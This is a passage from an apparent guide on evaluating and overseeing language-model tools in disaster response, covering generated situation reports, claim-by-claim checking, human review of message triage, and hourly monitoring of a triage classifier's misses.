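Kumar avoided that problem by comparing generated reports with professional ones from the same disasters. The study covers 121 professional reports and 261 generated ones on Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the 2017 earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and the 2018 floods in Kerala, India. Two DeepSeek models wrote the generated reports from HumAID tweets, reading up to 400 from a single day. Half of the prompts were general, and the other half named the 15 kinds of information. Other language models judged each report, scoring each kind of information 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent. The average was the report's completeness score.

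For Cyclone Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best group of generated reports averaged 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference isn't statistically significant (95% interval −0.049 to 0.059). The other three judges all scored the professional reports higher, with GPT-5.6 Luna giving them 0.845 and the generated reports 0.819.

The professional reports' scores are probably too low, because the judges saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report. More than half of those on the three main events, Idai, Irma and Maria, were longer than that. When Gemini judged 12 of the long ones in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, far more than the generated reports' lead of 0.006. Still, the generated reports covered nearly as many topics as the professional ones. They did so with more than headings, since capping the marks for empty or nearly empty sections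 lowered the best group's score only from 0.827 to 0.824.

The results for the figures were very different. Software extracted the numbers from each generated report and from the official reports and all the posts from the same day, then looked for exact matches.

| Event | Official figures found in the generated report | Official casualty figures found in it | Official figures found in the day's posts | Generated figures found in the day's posts |
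|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 85.4% |
| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% | 14.3% | 90.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% | 19.6% | 85.8% |

For Puebla and Kerala, the generated reports contained about 21% and 22% of the official figures, but each result is based on only eight pairs of reports.

The last two columns explain the first. The models mostly repeated numbers from the posts, and most official numbers weren't there. Kumar checked samples of the software's results by hand. Of 50 official figures that the software hadn't found in the posts, 45 were missing. Of 25 that it had found, only four referred to the same fact, and in the other 21 the number in the post counted something else. If those samples are typical, only about 11% of the official figures were in the posts.

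A stronger model reading the same posts would face almost the same limit, because the number of people registered in a camp or the tonnes of food in a warehouse come from registers and stock lists, which residents don't have. A newer model might reproduce some figures for a 2017 hurricane from its training data, but not for a flood that began this morning. Kumar suggests connecting drafting tools to the channels that official figures come from, and using social media to identify new needs and places for staff to verify. The study didn't test this.

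Generated reports were also worse than professional ones at giving their own date, issuing organisation and report number, by 0.20 to 0.46 for every combination of event and judge. An agency can easily fix much of this by having ordinary software fill in the header. Other gaps varied between disasters. With Luna as judge, generated reports trailed on displacement by 0.29 for Idai but only 0.07 for Maria, and were slightly ahead for Irma. A team that knows where its tool was weak in the last disaster therefore still has to check for new weaknesses in the next one.

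The completeness scores have had little human checking. Kumar alone marked 100 items by hand, all from Idai, and had also approved the list of 15 categories. Gemini gave the same mark on 91 of the 100. Luna, which provides the main check on the other events, agreed on 83% of items and did noticeably worse on generated reports than on professional ones. The list mainly reflects OCHA's practice, since OCHA wrote 44 of the 56 reports behind it. One of the DeepSeek models that wrote the generated reports also proposed the categories, which could favour its own output.

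The figure results don't depend on any judge or on the list. Their main weakness is that the input was a selected sample of English tweets. A full stream might contain more official figures, for instance in posts by the agencies. A generated figure that is missing from the official report is unverified, but not necessarily false.

### Why a similarity score can't replace a check

Vendors may offer a text-similarity score as evidence of quality because software can compute one in seconds. BERTScore, one of the best known, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context and measures how closely the words of two texts match. The generated text is usually compared with a professional report on the same event.

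In Kumar's study, more complete reports tended to get lower BERTScores. The correlation was between −0.43 and −0.47 on each of the three main events, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order. Length accounts for part of this, since more complete reports tended to be longer and longer reports got lower scores, but the correlation on Idai was still −0.25 after adjusting for length. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, had no significant relation to completeness. Gemini's ratings of each report's general quality, from 1 to 10, rose with completeness on Idai and fell with it on Irma and Maria, but none of these relations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

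Buntain and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023. Ranking the CrisisFACTS entries by BERTScore gave an order fairly similar to the assessors' (a rank correlation of 0.59 or 0.62, depending on the reference summary). But they ranked 18 systems by averages over many days, while Kumar looked mainly at individual reports. One of their two reference summaries also consisted of facts that the systems had found. Seeberger and Riedhammer noticed that the model behind the track's BERTScore takes at most 512 tokens, and the summaries were far longer, so it scored only part of each.

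An average score can roughly rank systems, but it doesn't show an editor which sentence in a draft is wrong. The latest contest, LT4CPR's *Automatic Situation Report Generation* (2026), asked teams to turn crisis posts into structured situation reports. According to Kumar, its official results average two similarity measures, BERTScore and BLEURT. A high ranking there doesn't prove that a tool produces complete reports.

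### Drafting from documents instead of posts

Decostanzi and colleagues built a system that uses better sources than tweets. It reads documents from ReliefWeb (the UN's humanitarian information service), other humanitarian sites and news outlets. They tested it on 1,117 documents about six natural disasters and seven conflicts or outbreaks of violence, with each event covering one week.

The system cuts the documents into four-sentence paragraphs and groups the paragraphs by topic. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filters out those that are vague, political or mainly about the past. Gemini then searches for relevant paragraphs and uses them to answer the remaining questions, with citations. Other software replaces citations whose text doesn't fit the claim, and GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries. A full report costs less than two dollars.

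Human annotators checked 983 claims and 1,146 citations in 130 answers. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the claims (citation recall) and partly supported another 5.9%. These add up to 82.3%, but the paper also reports that 86.6% of the claims had at least partial support. Between 13% and 18% of the claims therefore had no support in the passages they cited. Of the individual citations, 76.3% fully supported the claim they were attached to (citation precision).

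Decostanzi and colleagues found that 3.0% of citations were for invented content. Another 4.5% were for claims the model had inferred, sometimes by combining sources. Those inferences also need checking, since some may be double counts. In some answers, the model first said that the sources gave no clear answer, then speculated anyway.

Five experts, four from UNICEF and one from the humanitarian data organisation Data Friendly Space, compared the reports with those from SmartBook and a plain summariser. The paper gives rankings from four of them, and three preferred the new system. None of the three systems got particularly strong ratings for reliability. The experts had also advised on the new system's design, so their preference is weaker evidence than the citation counts.

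A report with good citations can still be outdated or incomplete. A document from Monday can fully support a claim that is wrong by Thursday, and the report can leave out information because the system answers only the questions it has generated.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

An editor can find all of these failures with four steps.

1. Split the draft into claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own.
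2. Trace each claim to a source, and write down the time of that source.
3. Compare every figure with the latest official one, making sure that both count the same thing in the same area.
4. Start from the records of needs and look for each one in the draft.

Suppose a model produces this invented draft at 17:30 on the second day of a flood:

> Flooding has killed 6 people and injured 31. About 2,500 people are staying in 9 shelters. Relief teams have given food and water to 1,900 people. The district hospital is running on a generator and has fuel for 12 hours. Crews have evacuated all 40 households on the north bank.

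Its five sentences contain eight claims.

| Claim | What the editor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people have died | Government bulletin, 17:00. The draft cited nothing | Correct, add the source |
| 31 people are injured | One post from 14:10, "31 hurt, not confirmed" | False certainty, mark as unconfirmed |
| 2,500 people are in shelters | Yesterday's report. Today's register lists 2,140 | Stale, replace |
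| There are 9 shelters | Today's register, 17:00 | Correct |
| 1,900 people have received food and water | 1,100 received food and 800 received water, in the same shelters | Double counting, give both figures |
| The hospital is on a generator | Call from the hospital, 17:00 | Correct |
| It has fuel for 12 hours | A post from 06:00. The hospital reported 1 hour left at 17:00 | Stale, replace |
| Crews have evacuated 40 households | Case log, 16:50: 40 households awaiting boats | Invented, replace |

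Only three of the eight claims are correct. Checking when a claim was made matters as much as checking its source, because the post about the hospital was accurate when its author wrote it. Comparing the draft with the previous report, as IOM advises, would also help. A shelter count that is identical two days in a row is worth confirming by phone.

Tracing a claim to its source shows only that the source contains it. The source may be a false post, so a claim that rests on a single unverified message should stay marked as unverified.

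The fourth step begins with the open urgent cases in the log. In this example, the editor finds 14 dialysis patients without treatment and four missing people, none of whom appear in the draft. The list of 15 kinds of information is a useful second check, though an agency should add categories it lacks, such as protection. If nothing has arrived on a topic, the report should read "no information received", because readers may take a missing section to mean that there is no need.

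Suppose the official record at 17:00 contains ten figures: 6 dead, 4 missing, 2,140 people in shelters, 9 shelters, 1,100 people given food, 800 given water, 1 hour of hospital fuel, 40 households awaiting evacuation, 14 dialysis patients and 2 closed bridges. The draft has seven figures, and only the numbers of deaths and shelters are correct. Its precision is therefore 2/7 (29%) and its recall is 2/10 (20%).

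Software that compared only the numbers would also accept the 40 households, since 40 appears in both texts. It would report a precision of 43% and a recall of 30%, and it would not flag the most dangerous sentence in the draft. Such software can also reject correct figures. OCHA tells authors to round figures to hundreds or thousands, so "2,100 people" should count as a match for 2,140.

Precision and recall are good for comparing tools but not for deciding whether to release a draft, because they give the closed bridges and the hospital's last hour of fuel the same weight. A simple rule works better for that decision: nobody should release a draft with an error or omission that would change what responders do before the next report. This draft breaks the rule at least three times. If planners believe it, the boats may go elsewhere overnight, nobody sends fuel, and 14 patients wait another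 day.

Checking goes faster if the tool meets the traceability requirement and also shows the supporting passage beside each claim. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (Zhang and Oussalah, 2026) describes software that did this for findings about aid programmes, attaching a snippet of text to each finding it extracted from ReliefWeb reports. On 100 reports annotated by experts, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 reached a weighted F1 of 94.2%, and the best commercial model reached 90.7%. Those scores measure how accurately the models sorted the findings, so an editor still has to read the snippets. At two minutes a claim, the eight claims above take 16 minutes and a report with 60 claims takes two hours, so editors have good reason to ask the tool for a short report.

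A second model can reasonably suggest which claims to check first, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's check of any claim. Decostanzi and colleagues used a model to judge whether answers were relevant, and its judgments matched people's 70.1% of the time. People had found 86.3% of the answers relevant, so if both figures cover the same answers, approving every answer would have matched people's judgments more often.

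Before buying a tool, an agency should run it on a past emergency for which it has the same-day official reports, giving the tool only what was available at the time. If 13% to 18% of the tool's claims lack support, as in the test by Decostanzi and colleagues, a random sample of 20 claims has only a 2% to 6% chance of containing no unsupported ones, so an afternoon's checking is enough to expose the problem. Showing that fewer than 1% of claims lack support takes about 300 claims with no failures, for the same reason as with missed messages. The agency should compare the completeness of the tool's reports with that of professional reports of the same type, not with a perfect score, because professional reports averaged only 0.71 to 0.85 in Kumar's three main events.

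Each draft also needs a check for personal data before release. Kumar found that generated reports can repeat phone numbers and email addresses from people's posts. A rescue crew needs the phone number of a family stranded on a roof, but a report for donors and the public should never include it.

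## Dividing the work between the model and human reviewers

Which mistakes human reviewers can correct depends on when the agency brings them in. An editor checking a draft report can open the case log and look for what the draft left out, but a reviewer who sees only the messages the model forwarded can't check the ones it discarded.

The table compares five arrangements for the day with 100,000 messages, 500 of them urgent. The system has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and reviewers take 20 seconds to read each message.

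| Arrangement | Errors people can still catch | Errors nobody sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model discards messages and people read the rest | False alarms among the 5,450 forwarded messages | 25 urgent messages among the discards | 30 hours |
| The model sorts the queue and people read all of it | Every ranking error, though perhaps too late | None, if staff reach the end | 556 hours |
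| People read everything and the model flags what they passed over | Their own oversights, when the model flags them | Urgent messages that both passed over | 556 hours, plus a second look at flagged messages |
| The model drafts a reply or case note and a person approves it | Anything the original message contradicts | Omissions, if the person reads only the draft | 30 hours, plus checking the drafts |
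| The model closes low-risk messages and passes on the rest | Errors in the messages it passes on | Urgent messages it closed | 111 hours, if it closes 80% |

### Filtering and sorting

When the model filters messages, reviewers receive 475 of the 500 urgent ones. If they recognise nine in ten of those, responders hear about 428. Having a second person read every forwarded message could recover most of the 47 that reviewers miss, but none of the 25 that the model discarded. Reviewers learn of a discarded urgent message only by luck, for instance when a neighbour reports the same emergency. A reviewer with a spare hour could read 180 randomly chosen discards, but would have less than a 5% chance of finding any of the 25.

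Having the model sort requests without discarding any avoids permanent misses. This suits a helpline that logs 1,000 requests a day, because two people can read that many in under three hours. The order still matters, because one reader would take five hours to reach a request ranked 900th. On the larger day, staff would go home long before the end of the queue, and any requests they hadn't reached would in effect be discarded without anyone having chosen the cutoff.

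### The model as a second reader

The best test of a model that checks people's work comes from ambulance dispatch. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Software transcribed emergency calls, and a classifier checked the transcripts for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the calls the classifier flagged.

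The researchers used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find the real cases, which left 654 calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. In 22 of the 318 cases with an alert, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest even with the warning on the screen.

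Blomberg and colleagues chose the trial's size to detect a 10-point improvement, but it had little chance of doing so because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of cases. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of about seven points.

Of the alerts assigned to dispatchers' screens, 82% were false. Dispatchers may have failed to act on more of them because of alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after many false ones, or because they trusted their own judgement, but the trial can't separate the two. Ignoring the alerts was probably a mistake, since an 18% chance of cardiac arrest is far above any sensible threshold for acting. If dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 (2.7%) more ambulances, or about 28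 for each extra arrest recognised.

Because of downtime, the classifier processed only three-quarters of the calls during the trial. This did little harm, since a dispatcher answered every call anyway, but a model that filtered messages before people saw them would need a fallback if it were down that often. Having people go first means somebody must handle every message, so this suits phone calls much better than a stream of posts.

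A model can also check calls a second time after they end. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a 911 centre whose staff review 3.32% of calls by hand, at an average of 11.5 minutes each. With so few calls reviewed, most wrongly closed calls stay undiscovered. The paper proposes language models for this work, and even a mediocre model could help by choosing which calls people review.

### Drafts that a person approves

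The evidence on drafting comes from medicine, where software drafts replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York between October 2023 and August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered, so staff had more to look through.

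Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. According to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. They were too long, included irrelevant or wrong medical details and left out follow-up questions. In a rescue queue, the follow-up question may be the most important part of the reply, because the answer supplies the missing address.

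An agency can avoid much of the extra work by having the model draft a reply only after a reviewer decides that a message needs an answer. At a minute per draft, checking 475 drafts takes about eight hours, while checking drafts for all 5,450 forwarded messages takes about 91.

### Closing low-risk messages and passing on uncertain ones

New Orleans uses an AI tool to handle some 911 calls. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the tool can answer only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. If the tool determines that the caller means the same crash, it can give an update. Otherwise, it passes the call to a person. The worst likely error is missing new information about the known crash, such as a passenger having stopped breathing. The agency has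 used the tool for about two years, but the article gives no count of such errors.

Broader rules need some measure of uncertainty. The model's confidence in its own label is a poor measure, since Han and colleagues' fine-tuned model was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Another option is to compare two models' labels. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), a medical study, found that agreement between two models was fairly reliable when both chose self-care, but not when both chose urgent review by a clinician. Its test set had only 26 emergencies, too few to establish a low miss rate.

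Applied to disaster messages, that result suggests letting two models close a message only when both put it in a harmless category, such as advertising. A message should go to a person if

- either model gives it a chance of being urgent above the agency's threshold,
- the models disagree about its category, or it fits none,
- either model gives no usable answer, or
- it is in a language or from a channel on which the system hasn't passed its tests.

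If two models each miss 5% of urgent messages and share half of those misses, forwarding every message that either one flags cuts the misses on the 100,000-message day from 25 to about 12. If their false alarms overlap to the same degree, reading time rises from 30 hours to 44. Two models trained on similar data may share far more than half their misses, which an agency can check by running both on its labelled messages.

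Fixed questions can also reduce unnecessary referrals. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa et al., 2026) tested language models on notes from medical phone calls. When models judged urgency directly, they rated up to half the cases too urgent. A system that instead selected the guideline nurses use and worked through its questions rated at most 2% of cases too urgent, and rarely rated a case too low. Most of the researchers work for the company that built the system. A flood service has no equally detailed guideline, but it could write a short one, with questions such as whether water has entered the building and whether the people can leave.

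### When volume triples and staffing doesn't

Two reviewers reading around the clock would together read 360 messages an hour, or 8,640 a day, which is more than the 5,450 forwarded on a normal day. If the incoming volume triples to 300,000 messages a day, the system forwards 16,350, or about 681 an hour, and the queue grows by about 321 messages every hour.

| Time since the surge began | Messages waiting | Wait for a new message, in order of arrival |
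|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 321 | 54 minutes |
| 6 hours | 1,930 | 5.4 hours |
| 24 hours | 7,710 | 21 hours |

Any message that arrives after the first 11 minutes misses the ten-minute deadline for a boat. If volume returns to normal after a day, the reviewers need another 58 hours to clear the queue. Sorting by score puts the most likely pleas first but doesn't give reviewers more time to read, so people whose messages scored low wait longest. The number of pleas that the model wrongly discards also triples, from 25 to 75.

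Some real surges are much larger than a tripling. Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Fire Department Builds 'Report Record Management System'* reports that emergency calls in Busan, South Korea, reached about 56 times their usual number when an underpass flooded and three people died.

Keeping up with triple the volume takes four reviewers on duty at all times. A system with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 1% would forward only 4,410 messages, which two reviewers could read. An agency that can't call in staff at night should therefore weigh the false-positive rate heavily when it chooses a system, and rehearse with triple the volume.

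Reviewers can also keep up by reading faster. At 10 seconds a message, two of them could read 17,280 a day and the queue would disappear. But *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which people rejected 48% of wrong AI predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The participants weren't emergency staff, and the effect may not hold everywhere. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes earlier findings on time pressure as contradictory. Still, an empty queue during a surge doesn't prove that reviewers are catching the model's errors.

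### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. In triage, a reviewer might pass over a real plea for help because the model ranked it low.

In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patient cases from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%, even though the patient's vital signs and lab results were on the screen.

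In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to each check ten figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The workers could see the tables, and the researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules of the task. A triage reviewer would presumably be more likely to notice that a model had changed "14 Mill Street" to "41 Mill Street" than that it had filed a dialysis patient under power cuts.

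Experiments like these may overstate how prone professionals are to automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay people or crowd workers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias, and the four that didn't all had experts doing tasks from their own field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to the bias than the general public. The authors credit training, though people who enter a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

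Dispatchers have also relied too little on software. In Copenhagen, they didn't act on enough good alerts. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that dispatchers made less use of software that proposes which ambulance to send as events became more complex. Staff may therefore use such a tool less during a disaster, even if their agency bought it for disasters.

Timing may explain the difference between these findings. A Copenhagen dispatcher was already talking to the caller when an alert appeared, and had probably formed a view of the case. The nursing students received the prediction along with the patient's data, before they had formed a view. If timing does explain the difference, reviewers should rate a message before the software shows them the model's score. None of these studies tested this directly, and if the queue is sorted by score, a message's position reveals much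 of the score even when the number is hidden.

### What helps reviewers

Reviewers need to see the original message beside the model's label, because without it they can only guess. The 31% result in the online experiment shows that seeing the message isn't enough. That experiment had no group without the message, so it can't show how much seeing it helped.

The evidence for showing reviewers the reasons behind a model's output is mixed, and all of it comes from medicine. In the Ohio State study, notes explaining the data had very little influence once the prediction appeared in a solid red bar. By contrast, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that showed nurses the main factors behind each alert and offered a fixed set of responses. Nurses dismissed only 5.9% of alerts in five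 months. However, the hospital had also involved staff in the design, so the reasons may not explain the low dismissal rate. Automation bias would also produce a low rate. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the Copenhagen tool gave no reasons, but reasons might not have changed what dispatchers did.

The model can probably best explain a triage decision to a reviewer by highlighting a phrase from the message, such as "roof" or "insulin is warm". The reviewer can check the phrase in a second, whereas a paragraph of the model's reasoning takes longer to read than the message.

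Varying the order means mixing some low-ranked messages in with the top ones, so that reviewers can't assume that the top messages are all urgent and the rest aren't. The evidence on this is only indirect. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this didn't change how people treated the next seven. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, after seeing its strengths before its weaknesses. Including one low-ranked message in every 20 takes up 5% of reading time and gives the agency some information about the ranking's errors.

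Planted test messages are messages known to be urgent that the software adds to the queue. Airport X-ray software similarly adds images of weapons to scans of real bags. If a team catches all 60 planted messages in a week, its true miss rate is probably below 5%. The agency can also measure automation bias by giving half the planted messages a falsely low score. Reviewers who catch 29 of 30 with the right score but only 21 of 30 with the wrong one are following the score. Staff should know that test messages exist, and the software has to intercept them before anyone sends rescuers.

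The reason to limit shift length is a long-standing finding in psychology that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half-hour. Domfeh and Dancy also mention fatigue among the volunteers who label tweets for the AIDR platform. Neither fact gives the right length for a triage shift, but an agency can estimate it by comparing how many planted messages reviewers miss early and late in a shift. Ten minutes' rest in every hour would cut the two reviewers' daily capacity from 8,640 messages to 7,200, so a roster for a surge has to account for the breaks.

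In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, but workers rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one required typing in the correct value. Reviewers should therefore be able to raise a message's priority with one click and fill in the details later.

### When no person is free

Many practitioners think a model should never decide alone. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws on workshops with American emergency managers, who held that AI must supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. The study of patient inquiries also advises against using any of the models it tested without human review. This view assumes that a person will judge the message in time to help.

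Supporters of automatic decisions point to callers who get no answer. Seoul's fire and ambulance service has 720 phone lines, and callers used to hear a recording when too many people rang at once. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* describes an AI that can take up to 240 waiting calls at the same time and puts urgent callers through to staff first. Smart City Korea (2025) presents this as a way to report an emergency without waiting on hold.

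The AI took 11,434 reports in its first four months and classed 2,250 of them as urgent. The city hasn't published how many of the other 9,184 were also urgent. If 1% were, the AI misclassified about 90 urgent reports. Whether that is bad depends on how long those people would have waited for the recording to end, which the city also hasn't published.

Working without a model is sometimes better than the model's supporters assume. Some 911 systems send overflow calls to a neighbouring county, and volunteers sorted the texts in Haiti. An agency that has a model to fall back on may also put less effort into finding human reviewers. But working without a model can also be as bad as supporters say. After a day of triple volume, the two reviewers would have a queue of 7,710 messages, including about 670 urgent ones, some of them nearly a day old.

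The disagreement narrows once "deciding" is split into separate actions. If the model orders the queue wrongly, a person can still find the message later. An automatic reply that asks for an address does little harm if it goes to the wrong person, as long as it doesn't promise help. Sending a boat is harder to justify, because at this system's 9% precision, ten of every eleven trips would be wasted while real cases waited. Closing a plea for rescue is the worst choice, since it helps the sender no more than leaving the message unread and removes the chance that someone reads it later.

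An agency that allows automatic action should follow New Orleans and write down exactly when it starts, for example when the oldest unread message has waited ten minutes. Automatic action should stop when a reviewer is free again, and that reviewer should begin with the messages the model handled alone. In the EU, a service using a high-risk system must still assign competent people to oversee it, so an unstaffed night shift would probably break the law.

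## Running the system while the disaster unfolds

The agency should write down beforehand how to check the triage system and when to stop relying on it, because people on shift in a disaster have little time to work this out. This procedure covers the first 72 hours and uses the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, 500 of them urgent. The system forwards 5,450 messages a day and discards about 95,000, and two reviewers are on duty at all times. On each shift, one named duty officer does the checks and has the authority to change how the system runs.

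### Before switching on

1. Send 100 labelled test messages through the live system, from the incoming channel to the reviewer's screen. They should include swearing, graphic injuries and every local language. Compare the results with those from the last test the system passed.
2. Disconnect the model for five minutes and check that messages still reach the reviewers.
3. Compare the provider's limit on requests per minute with the rate expected in the busiest hour.
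4. Ring the vendor's emergency number. Jensen and colleagues found that 68% of companies selling AI products relevant to emergency management don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help.
5. Look up the test messages in the log, including the discarded ones.

If a check fails, the agency should start with the fallback for that part and repair it later.

In the first hour, the model should score messages without discarding any. Meanwhile, ten volunteers can read a random sample of 600 of the hour's 4,200 messages in 20 minutes. About three will be urgent, which is too few to measure recall but enough to expose a serious failure. A model with 95% recall would score two or more of three urgent messages below the threshold less than 1% of the time.

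### Every hour

The reviewers receive about 227 messages in an average hour and can read 360, so they have time for some checks. The limits in this table are examples.

| Check | Staff time | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Read 25 discards drawn at random | 8 minutes | Any is urgent |
| Read 25 discards with scores just below the threshold | 8 minutes | Two or more are urgent |
| Resend the 100 test messages | None, if automatic | More than two move between forwarded and discarded |
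| Count the forwarded messages that reviewers confirm as urgent | 2 minutes | Fewer than 12 or more than 28, two hours running |
| Compare counts by category, language and district with earlier hours | 5 minutes | A count halves or doubles |
| Open the queue of messages the model couldn't process | 5 minutes | Any has waited more than five minutes |

The reviewers should confirm about 20 urgent messages an hour. At that average rate, the count will vary by chance but stay between 12 and 28 in about 95% of hours. It will fall outside that range three or four times in 72 hours, so a single hour outside it isn't enough reason to act. The reviewers have no spare time during a surge, so the agency should arrange for volunteers or another agency to take over the reading checks.

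### Estimating misses from the discards

Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts documents for a court case. They read a random sample of the rejected documents, a check called an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the two sides in an American patent dispute over a neck-worn fan signed an order requiring one.

Even if a sample of discarded messages contains no urgent ones, the system may still be missing many. By the 3/n rule, finding none in a sample of 600 is compatible with an urgent share of up to 0.5%, or 475 of the 95,000 discards. Since the system forwarded 475 urgent messages, its recall could be as low as 50%. To bound the misses at 50, the agency needs to find no urgent messages in a sample of about 5,700, which would take one person 32 hours to read, or 30 volunteers about an hour. Even a system that meets its target would usually fail this test. If it misses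 25 urgent messages a day, a sample of 5,700 contains one or two of them on average and has none only about 22% of the time.

A sample that does contain misses also gives a wide range. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, guidance from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discards. All the discards together then probably contain between 60 and 810 relevant documents, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. The same result in the flood example would mean 55 to 770 missed messages and recall between 38% and 90%. The recall range is narrower in the legal example because the reviewers had evidently already found several thousand relevant documents, so a few hundred misses lowered recall less.

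ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the messages a model discards can make recall look too high. Suppose 500 messages are urgent, and the model discards 25 and forwards 475 to reviewers. If reviewers recognise nine in ten of those they receive, responders hear about 428. Recall calculated from those 428 and the 25 discarded messages is 94%, but responders have heard about only 86% of the 500. Someone should therefore also reread a sample of the forwarded messages that reviewers closed.

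#### Sampling the doubtful messages more heavily

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on messages that the model nearly forwarded. Suppose the model discarded 95,000 messages, including 25 misses, and 20 of those misses are among the 5,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 400 of those 5,000 and 200 of the other 90,000, they find 1.6 misses on average, about ten times as many as in a random sample of 600. To estimate the total, they count each miss from the 5,000 as 12.5 misses, because they read one in 12.5 of those messages, and each miss from the rest as 450.

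Using the model's scores to choose which items people check saves a lot of reading when the scores are informative. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the items into groups and samples each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, it picks doubtful items more often and gives them less weight in the total. In the best case, the mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling with the same number of labels. In 1,000 repetitions of a simulated test in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 items from each of ten score bands gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

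The drawback is that finding no misses in 200 of the other 90,000 messages doesn't rule out 1,350 misses among them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also found that the gains can disappear when the scores are misleading, which is likely in a new kind of disaster. If the model confidently files dialysis patients under power cuts, their messages will score far from the threshold. The hourly round therefore checks 25 discarded messages with scores near the threshold and 25 chosen at random. The first group finds ordinary misses with few checks, and the second can find misses nobody expected.

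After 72 hours, staff will have read 1,800 random discards. If none was a miss, the upper limit is again 475 misses, but over three days, or about 160 a day. The pooled figure is an average, so it may not show that the system worked well on Monday and badly on Wednesday.

### Signs that the system no longer fits the event

Each sign of a poor fit also has harmless explanations, or explanations that have nothing to do with the model.

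| Sign | The system may be failing because | It could also mean | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of categories changes | It files a new need in the wrong place | Crews have reached most people, or a celebrity's post has brought a wave of sympathy | Read 50 messages from the category that grew |
| Reviewers disagree with it more often | It misreads the new messages | The reviewers are new, tired or following changed instructions | Have two people label the same 50 messages separately |
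| New words or places appear | It doesn't recognise them | The flood has spread, or people are copying a hoax | Search all messages, including discards, for the word |
| An area known to be hit goes silent | The filter drops its language or place names | Phone masts are down, or everyone has left | Count the area's messages before the filter, then phone or send someone |

New words are normal at the start of any disaster because, as Zhou and Zhan note, places, hashtags and needs differ strongly between events. They are more worrying when they keep appearing in messages the filter discards. Silence from an area needs the fastest response, because if the message count before the filter is also near zero, adjusting the model will not help. Responders should then treat the area as unassessed, as they would have had to in the parts of Türkiye without a network.

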